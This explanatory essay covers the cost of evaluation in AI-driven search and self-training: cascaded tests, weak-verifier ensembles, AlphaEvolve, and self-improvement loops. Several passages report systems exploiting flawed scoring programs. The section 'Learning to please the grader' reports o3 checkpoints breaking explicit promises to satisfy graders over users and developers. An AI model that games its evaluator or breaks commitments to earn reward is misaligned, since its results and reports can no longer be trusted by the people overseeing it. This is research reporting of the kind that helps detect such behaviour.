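A laboratory that can run only a few hundred thorough tests can still choose which candidates to test. It can also combine several poor judgments into a better one, or use what it has learned from earlier tests to propose better candidates. Each method can save a lot of testing, but each relies on assumptions that often fail.

### Cheap tests first

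Suppose 10 out of 10,000 candidates are good, and a company has three tests that cost 1, 10 and 100 per candidate. Each test accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Running the most expensive test on every candidate would cost 1,000,000. The table shows what happens if the company starts with the cheapest test and runs each later test only on candidates that the previous one accepted.

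| Test | Candidates tested | Total cost | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 999 |
| Second | 1,008 | 10,080 | 8.1 | 99.9 |
| Third | 108 | 10,800 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

The whole sequence costs about 31,000. Its precision is 42%, compared with 0.9% for the most expensive test alone, but it loses 27% of the good candidates instead of 10%.

These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests make the same errors, the 1,008 candidates that pass the first test also pass the other two, so precision stays at 0.9% while the cost rises to about 121,000. Real tests usually share some errors but not others. A computer simulation of a battery and a week of laboratory testing catch different problems, but both can miss a fault that takes five years to appear.

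If the tests' errors are independent, the company should start with the test that has the lowest cost per rejected candidate. This is not always the cheapest test, because a cheap test that rejects almost nothing saves little. A test that costs 1 per candidate and rejects 1% of candidates costs 100 per rejection, while one that costs 10 and rejects 90% costs about 11, so the company should run the second test first.

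Later tests can't recover a good candidate that an earlier one rejected. A more lenient first test would keep more good candidates. If it accepted 99% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, the sequence would end with 8.0 good candidates instead of 7.3, but it would use more than twice the resources, and the share of final candidates that are good would be half as large.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error. New programs face small tests first, and only promising ones go on to harder tests. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that shorten text before a language model answers questions about it. The threshold for passing is lenient at first, which makes sense because a small sample of questions can make a good program look bad. It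 rises as the sample grows to half of the question pool.

### Combining weak evaluators

Language models that judge the same answers differ in accuracy, so a plain vote gives bad judges too much influence. Finding out which judges are good normally takes many answers already marked right or wrong. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Weaver that estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree with each other, so it needs marked answers for only about 1% of the questions.

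As a simplified example, suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, whether or not the answer being judged is correct, and their errors are independent. Someone who doesn't know these accuracies can still count how often the judges agree. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 58% of the time, and B and C 56%.

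Let x be twice a judge's accuracy minus one. For any two judges, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their x values. That product is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. The square of A's x is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64. Assuming that A does better than chance, A's x is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

The accuracies then determine the weights. When A accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The factor is 4 for B and 1.5 for C. If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds are multiplied by 9 ÷ (4 × 1.5) = 1.5, so A's judgment outweighs the other two combined.

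Weaver solves a larger version of this problem. It converts every score to a yes or no, discards the worst judges, and estimates a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each remaining judge by fitting all the pairs at once. It gets the base rate from the marked answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it with 33 evaluators and 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model.

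| Share of questions answered correctly | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

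With majority voting, success fell short of coverage by about 20 points on average, and Weaver reduced this gap to about 4. (The paper's title uses "generation-verification gap" for this difference, rather than for what a model gains by filtering its own outputs.) Running so many evaluators takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained one small model to imitate the evaluators' combined verdict. It kept about 98% of the accuracy. They say it cut the computation needed for judging by 99.97%, although their computing figures imply about 97%.

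The method's weak point is its assumption that judges make independent errors. When judges share errors, it can overestimate their accuracy. Suppose B and C are each right only 60% of the time but are near-copies that agree on 95% of answers, while A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation then puts the accuracy of B and C at 97% and that of A at 58%, so the worst judges get the most weight. Language models often share errors, and using 33 of them doesn't remove the problem.

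In a later test, Iyengar picked the answer with the highest Weaver score and got 86–93% right on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when individual judges made the selection. But on 646 GPQA questions, the same method got only about 43%, less than a single call to a randomly chosen judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but the two tests used different sets of questions, so the reason for the lower score is unclear. Saad-Falcon's team also found that Weaver performs poorly on very difficult problems with few correct answers to choose from.

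### Putting judgment into the generator

Another way to save on judging is to learn from past judgments which candidates are worth proposing. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, did this for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The program then explores possible lines of play, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

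Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and Q is the average estimated result from exploring it so far. The search has tried this move n times and all moves from the position a total of N times, and c is a constant. The search tries promising moves most often, but a move's score gradually rises while the search is trying others.

AlphaZero played against itself, using a search to choose its moves, and trained a neural network to predict those moves and who won. The network could then quickly approximate the search's slow judgments, which gave the next search better moves to consider. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

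However, a search guided this way can miss a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. Suppose the favorite move has P = 0.5 and a steady Q of 0.1, c is 1, and untried moves start with a Q of 0. A move with P = 0.01 gets its first try after about 190 tries of the favorite, but a move with P = 0.0001 gets its first try only after about a million. AlphaZero added random noise to the probabilities during training to reduce this risk. The rules of the game also always determined the winner correctly, which exposed the network's mistakes.

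DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve applied a similar approach to computer programs, using a language model to generate candidates. The user supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve gives the model some earlier programs with their scores, prompts it for a change, runs the result and stores it with its score. Past scores therefore influence what the model proposes next.

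A system that proposes better candidates can test fewer of them and give each a slower, more thorough test. FunSearch needed millions of candidates, and each test could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of candidates, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on each. The total amount of computing is similar, since a million 20-minute tests take as much as about 3,300 tests of 100 hours.

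If scoring is very fast, AlphaEvolve can instead write programs that search for solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so one slow request to the language model could lead to millions of quick tests. They tried 67 problems, matched the best known solution on most and improved on several. Novikov and colleagues had earlier beaten the best known result on about 20% of more than 50 problems. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969.

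Newer systems let the generator do some of its own testing. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote rules for packing each item into a bin before seeing the next one. The models couldn't see the official test cases, but they could run experiments on cases they invented before submitting a rule. One model found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps smaller than the smallest item, and designed a rule to avoid such gaps. The final rules used 3.4–4.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum with experiments, and 5.5–6.3% more without them.

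On a second task, finding the equations behind sets of data, the system recovered 11 of 12 equations exactly or almost exactly after 316 official evaluations. Without experiments, it recovered 6 after 3,988. But the experiments are evaluations too, and they made the language model 2.6 to 13 times as expensive to run on the packing task and a similar one in factory scheduling. The invented cases also resembled the official ones because Peng and colleagues had told the models how the official cases were generated. Drug designers have no such description of how patients will respond.

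All these systems depend on the scoring program, and a search can exploit its flaws. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a function that must be positive everywhere. If the scoring program checks only a thousand points, the function can drop below zero between them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, requires users to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, but this is difficult even for a simple task.

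*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used a standard benchmark in which programs schedule 100 transactions. The scoring program didn't check that a schedule included all of them. In two of one method's forty runs, the program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Someone who did only one run would probably have missed the flaw.

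Formal checks can close some of these gaps. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine teams of AI agents with such checks to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion energy. Some problems also have very simple scores. In August 2026, Cognizant reported in *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* that an agent built on Claude had fitted 27 circles into a square, with the sum of their radii 0.023% larger than the previous record. A separate program can confirm the result in a fraction of a second.

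Many problems have no such score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* recommends AlphaEvolve when a program can measure a solution, typically within minutes, and advises against it for data such as protein structures and images. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap and clear evaluators. Researchers in those fields can optimize a simulation or a prediction instead, but the result will be only as good as that substitute.

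Even in mathematics, people supply much of the judgment when they decide how to score solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up each problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Keeping varied candidates

A score that correctly identifies the final goal can still misdirect the search along the way. For example, robots in a maze might be scored on how close they get to the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, the highest-scoring robots will all gather in that dead end, because the real route first leads away from the exit.

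The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the score and selecting for novelty. Their method, novelty search, measures a robot's novelty as the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots. Once many robots have reached the dead end, another robot that ends there has almost no novelty, so the search spreads out and eventually reaches the exit. In a difficult maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while selection by distance from the exit succeeded in 3.

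The maze favored novelty search because its outer walls limited where the robots could go. Without those walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into empty space, and novelty search did hardly better than search guided by the ordinary score. Most searches for ideas resemble the open maze, because ideas can be new but useless in practically unlimited ways.

Someone also has to decide which differences count. If each feature of a candidate has ten possible levels, two features give 100 kinds of candidate, and ten features give 10 billion. A search that tracks too few features can overlook an important difference, but tracking too many makes nearly every candidate count as new. Novelty search also needs an evaluator at the end to recognize that a robot has reached the exit.

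MAP-Elites is a compromise that uses both novelty and score. It sorts candidates into cells by features such as a program's length and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. A short program that scores 80 can therefore survive alongside a long one that scores 95, and may later lead to something better than either. Peng and colleagues use this method, and AlphaEvolve's database combines a similar idea with separate populations that develop in parallel.

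Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improved the one they cared about. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results by adding a cheap model to a strong one, perhaps because the cheap model produced different approaches. Running more separate searches can also help, but how much depends on the method. When Oved and colleagues compared three methods for planning data transfers, the one that did worst with a single run did best when they kept the best of forty runs.

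But variety can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If skipping transactions raises the score for short and long programs alike, MAP-Elites will keep a cheating program in every cell where it finds one. The archive will then hold programs of many lengths that are useless because they skip transactions.

### When to stop sampling and start judging

With a pass-or-fail test, the success formula shows when more candidates stop helping. If the test accepts a share s of all candidates, about 3 ÷ s candidates are enough to reach 95% of the highest possible success rate. With a base rate of 0.001, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 275 candidates give a success rate of 7.9%, and adding more can raise it to at most 8.3%.

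On average, the test accepts three of those 275 candidates. Giving those three a second test, equally accurate but with independent errors, raises the success rate to about 20%. It also raises the ceiling to 89%, which makes generating more candidates worthwhile again. With 3,000 candidates, the success rate would rise to 83%. The rule is therefore to generate candidates until the success rate nears the ceiling, then improve the judging, and generate more once the ceiling has risen. If the second test repeats the errors of the first, the ceiling stays where it was and the extra testing is wasted.

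When an evaluator gives scores, limited resources can go toward generating more candidates or scoring each one more times. Suppose generating a candidate and scoring it once each take one unit of resources, and 1,000 units are available. Suppose also that the scoring error has a standard deviation three times that of the true values (σ = 3). If repeated scores have independent errors, averaging them gives the following results.

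| Candidates | Scores for each | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 19 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 49 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 99 | 1.47 |

The best of these plans uses 95% of the budget for judging. With a much better judge (σ = 0.5), one to three scores per candidate all give about 2.7, so extra scores add little.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) derives a rule from experiments with language models that check solutions. As the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. Iyengar gives the fitted exponents as 0.57 and 0.39, so with a hundred times the budget, one would generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each about 6 times as often.

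However, no fixed split works everywhere. When Iyengar adapted this rule to other settings, it nearly matched the best possible plan on MATH-500 but scored 1.2 points below it on GPQA. Using one judge call per answer also came close to the best plan on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA. Always using nine calls fell short on both.

Iyengar's alternative is to run a small pilot on a few dozen candidates per problem, find out which are correct, measure how often the evaluator is wrong and how often it repeats its errors, and calculate the best plan from those measurements. The best version of this method came within 0.65 points of the ideal plan in every setting. Stopping work on a problem once the test accepts an answer also reduced spending by 5–25% without lowering success.

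But a pilot requires knowing which of its candidates are good. That is easy for mathematics questions with published answers, but for batteries meant to last ten years, the pilot alone would take a decade.

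## Systems that learn from the outputs they approve

When outside results take years to arrive, a language model can still be trained using its own judgment. It answers a set of questions many times, judges the answers, and trains on the ones it approves. The updated model then repeats the process. AlphaZero also learned from its own play, but the rules of the game determined who had won. A model that judges its own answers may approve wrong ones and then learn to repeat them.

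*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" for any loop of this kind that runs without people continually correcting it, even if another model or an automatic grader helps. Loops without such help are the most puzzling, because the model that made the mistakes also judges the outputs.

### One round of the loop

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a single round with a word problem. Someone earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. A model writes five answers, of which three are right and the others give $6 and $8. It then labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect", approving two of the right answers and the one that gives $8. This filtering raises the share of right answers from 60% to 66.7%, so the generation-verification gap is 6.7 percentage points.

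For the general definition, let J(G) be the average quality of the answers from a generator G. An evaluator E scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If G[w(E)] stands for G's answers after this weighting, then

gap(G, E) = J(G[w(E)]) − J(G)

(Song and colleagues call the two models f and g, but f already stands for the false positive rate.) In a self-improvement loop, G and E are the same model. If answers are either right or wrong and the evaluator either accepts or rejects them, the gap is the precision minus the base rate, which works out to

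gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) ÷ s

where s is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts. In the babysitting example, p = 0.6, t = 2/3, f = 1/2 and s = 0.6, which again gives 0.067. The gap is positive only if t is larger than f. An evaluator that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones is useless, and so is one that accepts 10% of each, however strict it seems.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the distance from a perfect score and then averages over questions. In the example, the relative gap is 0.067 ÷ 0.4, or about 17%.

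If the model learns to imitate the approved answers perfectly, its accuracy rises by the size of the gap. Training can also raise the score for unrelated reasons. Two models in the study gained more than the gap in their first round because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test required. Measuring the gap directly avoids mistaking such gains for better reasoning.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

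Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of several sizes and families. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging, so training on the answers they approved would not have helped. With the more reliable methods, such as having the model explain its judgment and then give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the amount of computing used in pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text). The researchers conjecture that the relative gap increases by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, though the increase differs between model families. The ordinary gap showed no such trend.

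The ordinary gap shows no clear trend with model size because a larger model is a better judge but also makes fewer and subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues used one model to generate answers and another to judge them, a larger judge increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it. On grade-school word problems, the smallest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 3.4 points when it judged its own answers and 24.9 points when the largest one judged them. When the smallest model judged the largest one's answers, the gap was −4.1 points, meaning that filtering made the results worse.

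The next table shows the results for two other tasks.

| Qwen-2 model (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result is easy to explain, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against. The Sudoku result is more surprising. Anyone can check a finished 4-by-4 grid by looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest model benefited from checking. Song and colleagues suggest that, during training, the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked but very little Sudoku. A particular model can therefore be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle.

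In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a substantial gap between models' ability to recognize facts and their ability to answer questions about them. They trained eight open models on invented statements, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognize a true statement before they could answer the corresponding question. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to answer the question before the ability to recognize the statement.

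The same pattern appeared in large commercial models. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers that well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise the share of correct answers from about 50% to 87%.

Song and colleagues' trivia results suggest it wouldn't. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, which a model is more likely to find plausible. The two studies also used different models and facts. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a model's answers, so their results show that models can recognize facts they can't recall, but not that a self-training loop could use this ability.

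They also found one way such a loop could preserve outdated information. When they changed the answer to an invented question and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a filter with this flaw would approve both.

A more recent test with mathematics problems shows how much a model can lose by choosing badly among its own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini answer 86 competition problems eight times each. At least one answer was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right answer on only 36 (41.9%). Jain reports that the model's choices captured 36% of the possible improvement over a single answer. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time, so choosing among eight still raised accuracy by about 7 points.

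The score rose 3.5 points when a stronger model from another family chose the answers, and fell 2.3 points when a weaker one did. These differences amount to three and two problems, so they could easily be due to chance. Jain also argues that the loss from bad choices grows as models get better at generating answers, but a comparison of two model families is weak evidence for a trend.

### Why the gains stop

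When Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell about as fast for models with 7 billion parameters as for those with 72 billion. With a cruder method, which used the probability the model gave to the word "correct", the gap was almost gone after one round.

If t and f stayed the same, the loop would not stall. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t ÷ f. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, a model that starts at 60% would reach 75%, then 86%, then 92%, and approach 100%.

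But filtering changes the mix of wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 30% contain obvious mistakes, and 20% are wrong but convincing. The model accepts everything except the obvious mistakes. After training on the accepted answers, it is right 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71% of the time, and all its mistakes are convincing. In the second round it accepts every answer, so t and f are both 1 and the gap is zero. Further rounds only train the model to keep answering as it does.

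On some questions the filter may favor wrong answers. With t = 0.4 and f = 0.8, a model that starts at 60% would fall to 43%, then 27%, then 16%. A loop can therefore raise average accuracy while making certain right answers very rare. Song and colleagues found signs of this. After several rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. They suggest that the model had failed to approve unusual right answers, so training made it stop giving them.

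Better filters can help for a while. The methods of judging often disagreed, and keeping only the answers that passed several of them usually increased the gap.

### Knights and knaves

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model does when it judges its own answers instead of using the true ones. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

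Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered each puzzle eight times and judged each answer sixteen times. The researchers kept only the answers that at least 60% of the verdicts approved or at least 60% rejected, then trained the model to prefer the approved answers to the rejected ones. The training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

| Training | Accuracy on test puzzles |
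|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with the model's own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with true answers | 53.2% |

A second round of training added 2.6 points when it used the model's own verdicts and 12.5 when it used true answers. The model could still learn from these puzzles, so the stall came from its judgment.

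Qi and colleagues identify the rejection of right answers as an important bottleneck. In a sample of 100 answers, the model accepted only 26 of the 50 right ones. A large search can mostly make up for false rejections with extra attempts, but this model had only eight attempts per puzzle. If it solves a hard puzzle 10% of the time, eight attempts produce 0.8 right answers on average, and rejecting about half of those leaves about 0.4 to learn from.

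False acceptances mattered too. The model accepted 21 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 9 after one round, while the number of right answers it accepted rose from 26 to 31. A smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its approval was therefore almost no guide to whether an answer was right, and training on its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 8.4% at best.

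A larger version of Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, did much better, reaching 52.8%. It criticized and rewrote its answers, then trained on the pairs in which it had judged the original incorrect and the rewrite correct. Training on true answers gave 53.6%, so on this task a model's own judgment can work almost as well as the true answers. Training on a broader collection of problems, many of which had no answer that a program could check, gave much smaller gains. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.8% to 77.4%.

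### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own outputs without outside help receives no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this training can still improve the model by bringing out "hidden knowledge" that it doesn't use when it simply answers. They call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its answers on those it already rates highly.

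Suppose a model begins an answer with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in either of two ways, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model takes the most likely option at each step, it begins with A and misses the most probable answer. Real answers can have thousands of steps, which can make the most probable one extremely hard to find, even though calculating the probability of a particular answer is easy.

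Huang and colleagues used this probability as the model's score for its own answers. They drew 50 answers to each question and picked the most probable. In tests with seven models and six tasks, this often beat taking the most likely option at every step. Models also improved when trained on the selected answers. The researchers prove that this training works if the original model produces highly rated answers often enough. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward, can relax this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers. Both methods train the model to give answers it rates highly, which helps only if those answers tend to be right.

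The knights and knaves results fit the sharpening account well. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its coverage with 32 attempts hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

Sharpening, which trains a model to prefer its most probable answers, can ruin the model if pushed too far. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) sharpened small models with reinforcement learning. One model reached 63.5% on MATH-500, then collapsed to 19.6%. Each additional word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the training favored very short answers. When the reward was for correct answers instead, the same model reached 66.9% and stayed there.

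When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of short answers, sharpening no longer caused a collapse, though it still gave lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers. The collapse is therefore evidence against using raw probability as a score, but it doesn't show that every form of self-judgment will fail the same way.

### What outside feedback adds

A grader that compares answers with known solutions supplies new information, because it can reject an answer that the model rates as certainly correct. This is a good reason not to apply the limits of closed loops to all training on a model's outputs. But the grader can judge only the answers the model produces. A common method of reinforcement learning draws several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing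 from that question. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being correct and the method draws eight per question, all eight are wrong more than 99% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a "sharpening" view, in which training only reweights answers the model could already give, and a "discovery" view, in which it can produce new patterns of reasoning. Its experiments suggest that both happen. Rewarding right answers made a model reuse more phrases from its earlier successes, while penalizing wrong answers led it to write more phrases it had never used before. This is only a rough measure, because new phrases don't necessarily express new reasoning.

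Another way to compare the two views is to check whether training increases coverage. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a model with 14 billion parameters raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems when each had 64 attempts. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model and "does not expand" what it can do, but one experiment that cost about three dollars is weak evidence for such a general claim.

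In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on grade-school word problems. Coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also conclude that training sharpened existing abilities, because the original model could already solve almost all the problems with enough attempts. Mittal and colleagues likewise found that rewarding correct answers improved results for both single and repeated attempts.

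Coverage alone can't settle the disagreement. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 256 attempts have a 23% chance of including a success. If training raises the rate to one in a hundred, the chance rises to 92%, even though the model gives no answer it couldn't have given before. This is still a large improvement for someone running a search, because each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed.

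### Training a model to judge

If weak judgment makes a loop stall, an obvious remedy is to train the judgment too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

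| Model (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The figures are averages over six sets of problems. Learning to judge made the models about as good at solving problems as practice at solving them did. Learning to judge also shortened their answers, to about a quarter of the length for the largest model.

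The reverse was less reliable. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve problems had improved the smallest model's judgment by only 0.4 points, compared with 16.7 for training to judge. It improved the largest model's judgment by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 from training to judge, but made the middle-sized model's judgment worse. The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check them, which is too strong given the largest model's improvement.

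Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained models to criticize answers as well as accept or reject them. They studied loops in which a model writes a solution, an evaluator criticizes it and the model tries again. An untrained evaluator's scores kept rising over the rounds while accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers noticed that a model often can't find the mistake in a solution by itself but can when it also sees a correct solution. So they trained the evaluator to match the criticism it gave when shown the correct solution, but without seeing that solution.

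After twenty rounds of revision on a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained evaluator and 20.6% with the untrained one. The gap was much larger on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 21.0% with the trained evaluator and 2.1% with the untrained one.

Criticism also helped a generator that Wu and Raghunathan had trained with ordinary rewards for right answers until it stopped improving. They let it revise its work in response to the trained evaluator's comments and rewarded it if the final answer was right. Its accuracy on the hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7% even on its first attempt, before it received any comments.

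In a related test, training with the model's own untrained criticism raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8%, while training with the trained evaluator's criticism raised it to 31.2%. A model that plateaus therefore may not have reached the limit of its ability, since using the same answer key differently can produce further gains.

But these experiments all used an answer key. Chen and colleagues needed it to tell the model whether its judgments were right, and Wu and Raghunathan needed it to reward correct final answers. The two studies are good evidence that training can improve judgment and that better judgment helps generation, but they don't show that a model can train its judgment in a field where nobody knows the right answers.

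### Learning to please the grader

Outside feedback can also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of doing the task as intended. As long as the grader rewards what developers and users want, this model behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task, so good scores can't distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each.

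Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward finishing | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward honesty |
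|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed by 16 points early in training and 78 points late. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned that graders reward finishing. This suggests that the late version had been behaving as if completing the task were what counted.

Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test with harmless details of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents instead set users and leaders against each other, or against a fictional law, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply respond more to any invented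 document. The method also correctly identified whose preferences most influenced models that the researchers had trained to please a particular group.

The evidence covers coding tasks and one training run of an older model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. It still shows a risk that training can change how the generator behaves on later tasks, including ones where nobody checks the result. This risk doesn't arise when someone only selects the highest-scoring output. Adding more training tasks may not correct the problem, since a model that accurately predicts what its grader will reward earns the same rewards as one that does what its developers intended.

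## Does judging limit self-improvement?

Self-training improves a model without changing its design. An AI system that could do AI research might design its successor, which could then design the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Its speed would depend partly on how long it takes to find out whether a new design is better.

### Good's argument

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the classic argument, which the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

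The argument assumes that the machine can recognize a better design. If the machine proposes a hundred successors and only one is an improvement, it gains nothing unless it can find that one. Good's definition partly covers this, because judging designs is also an intellectual activity. But some of the judging may require building the new machine and testing it, and a cleverer judge can't necessarily speed that up.

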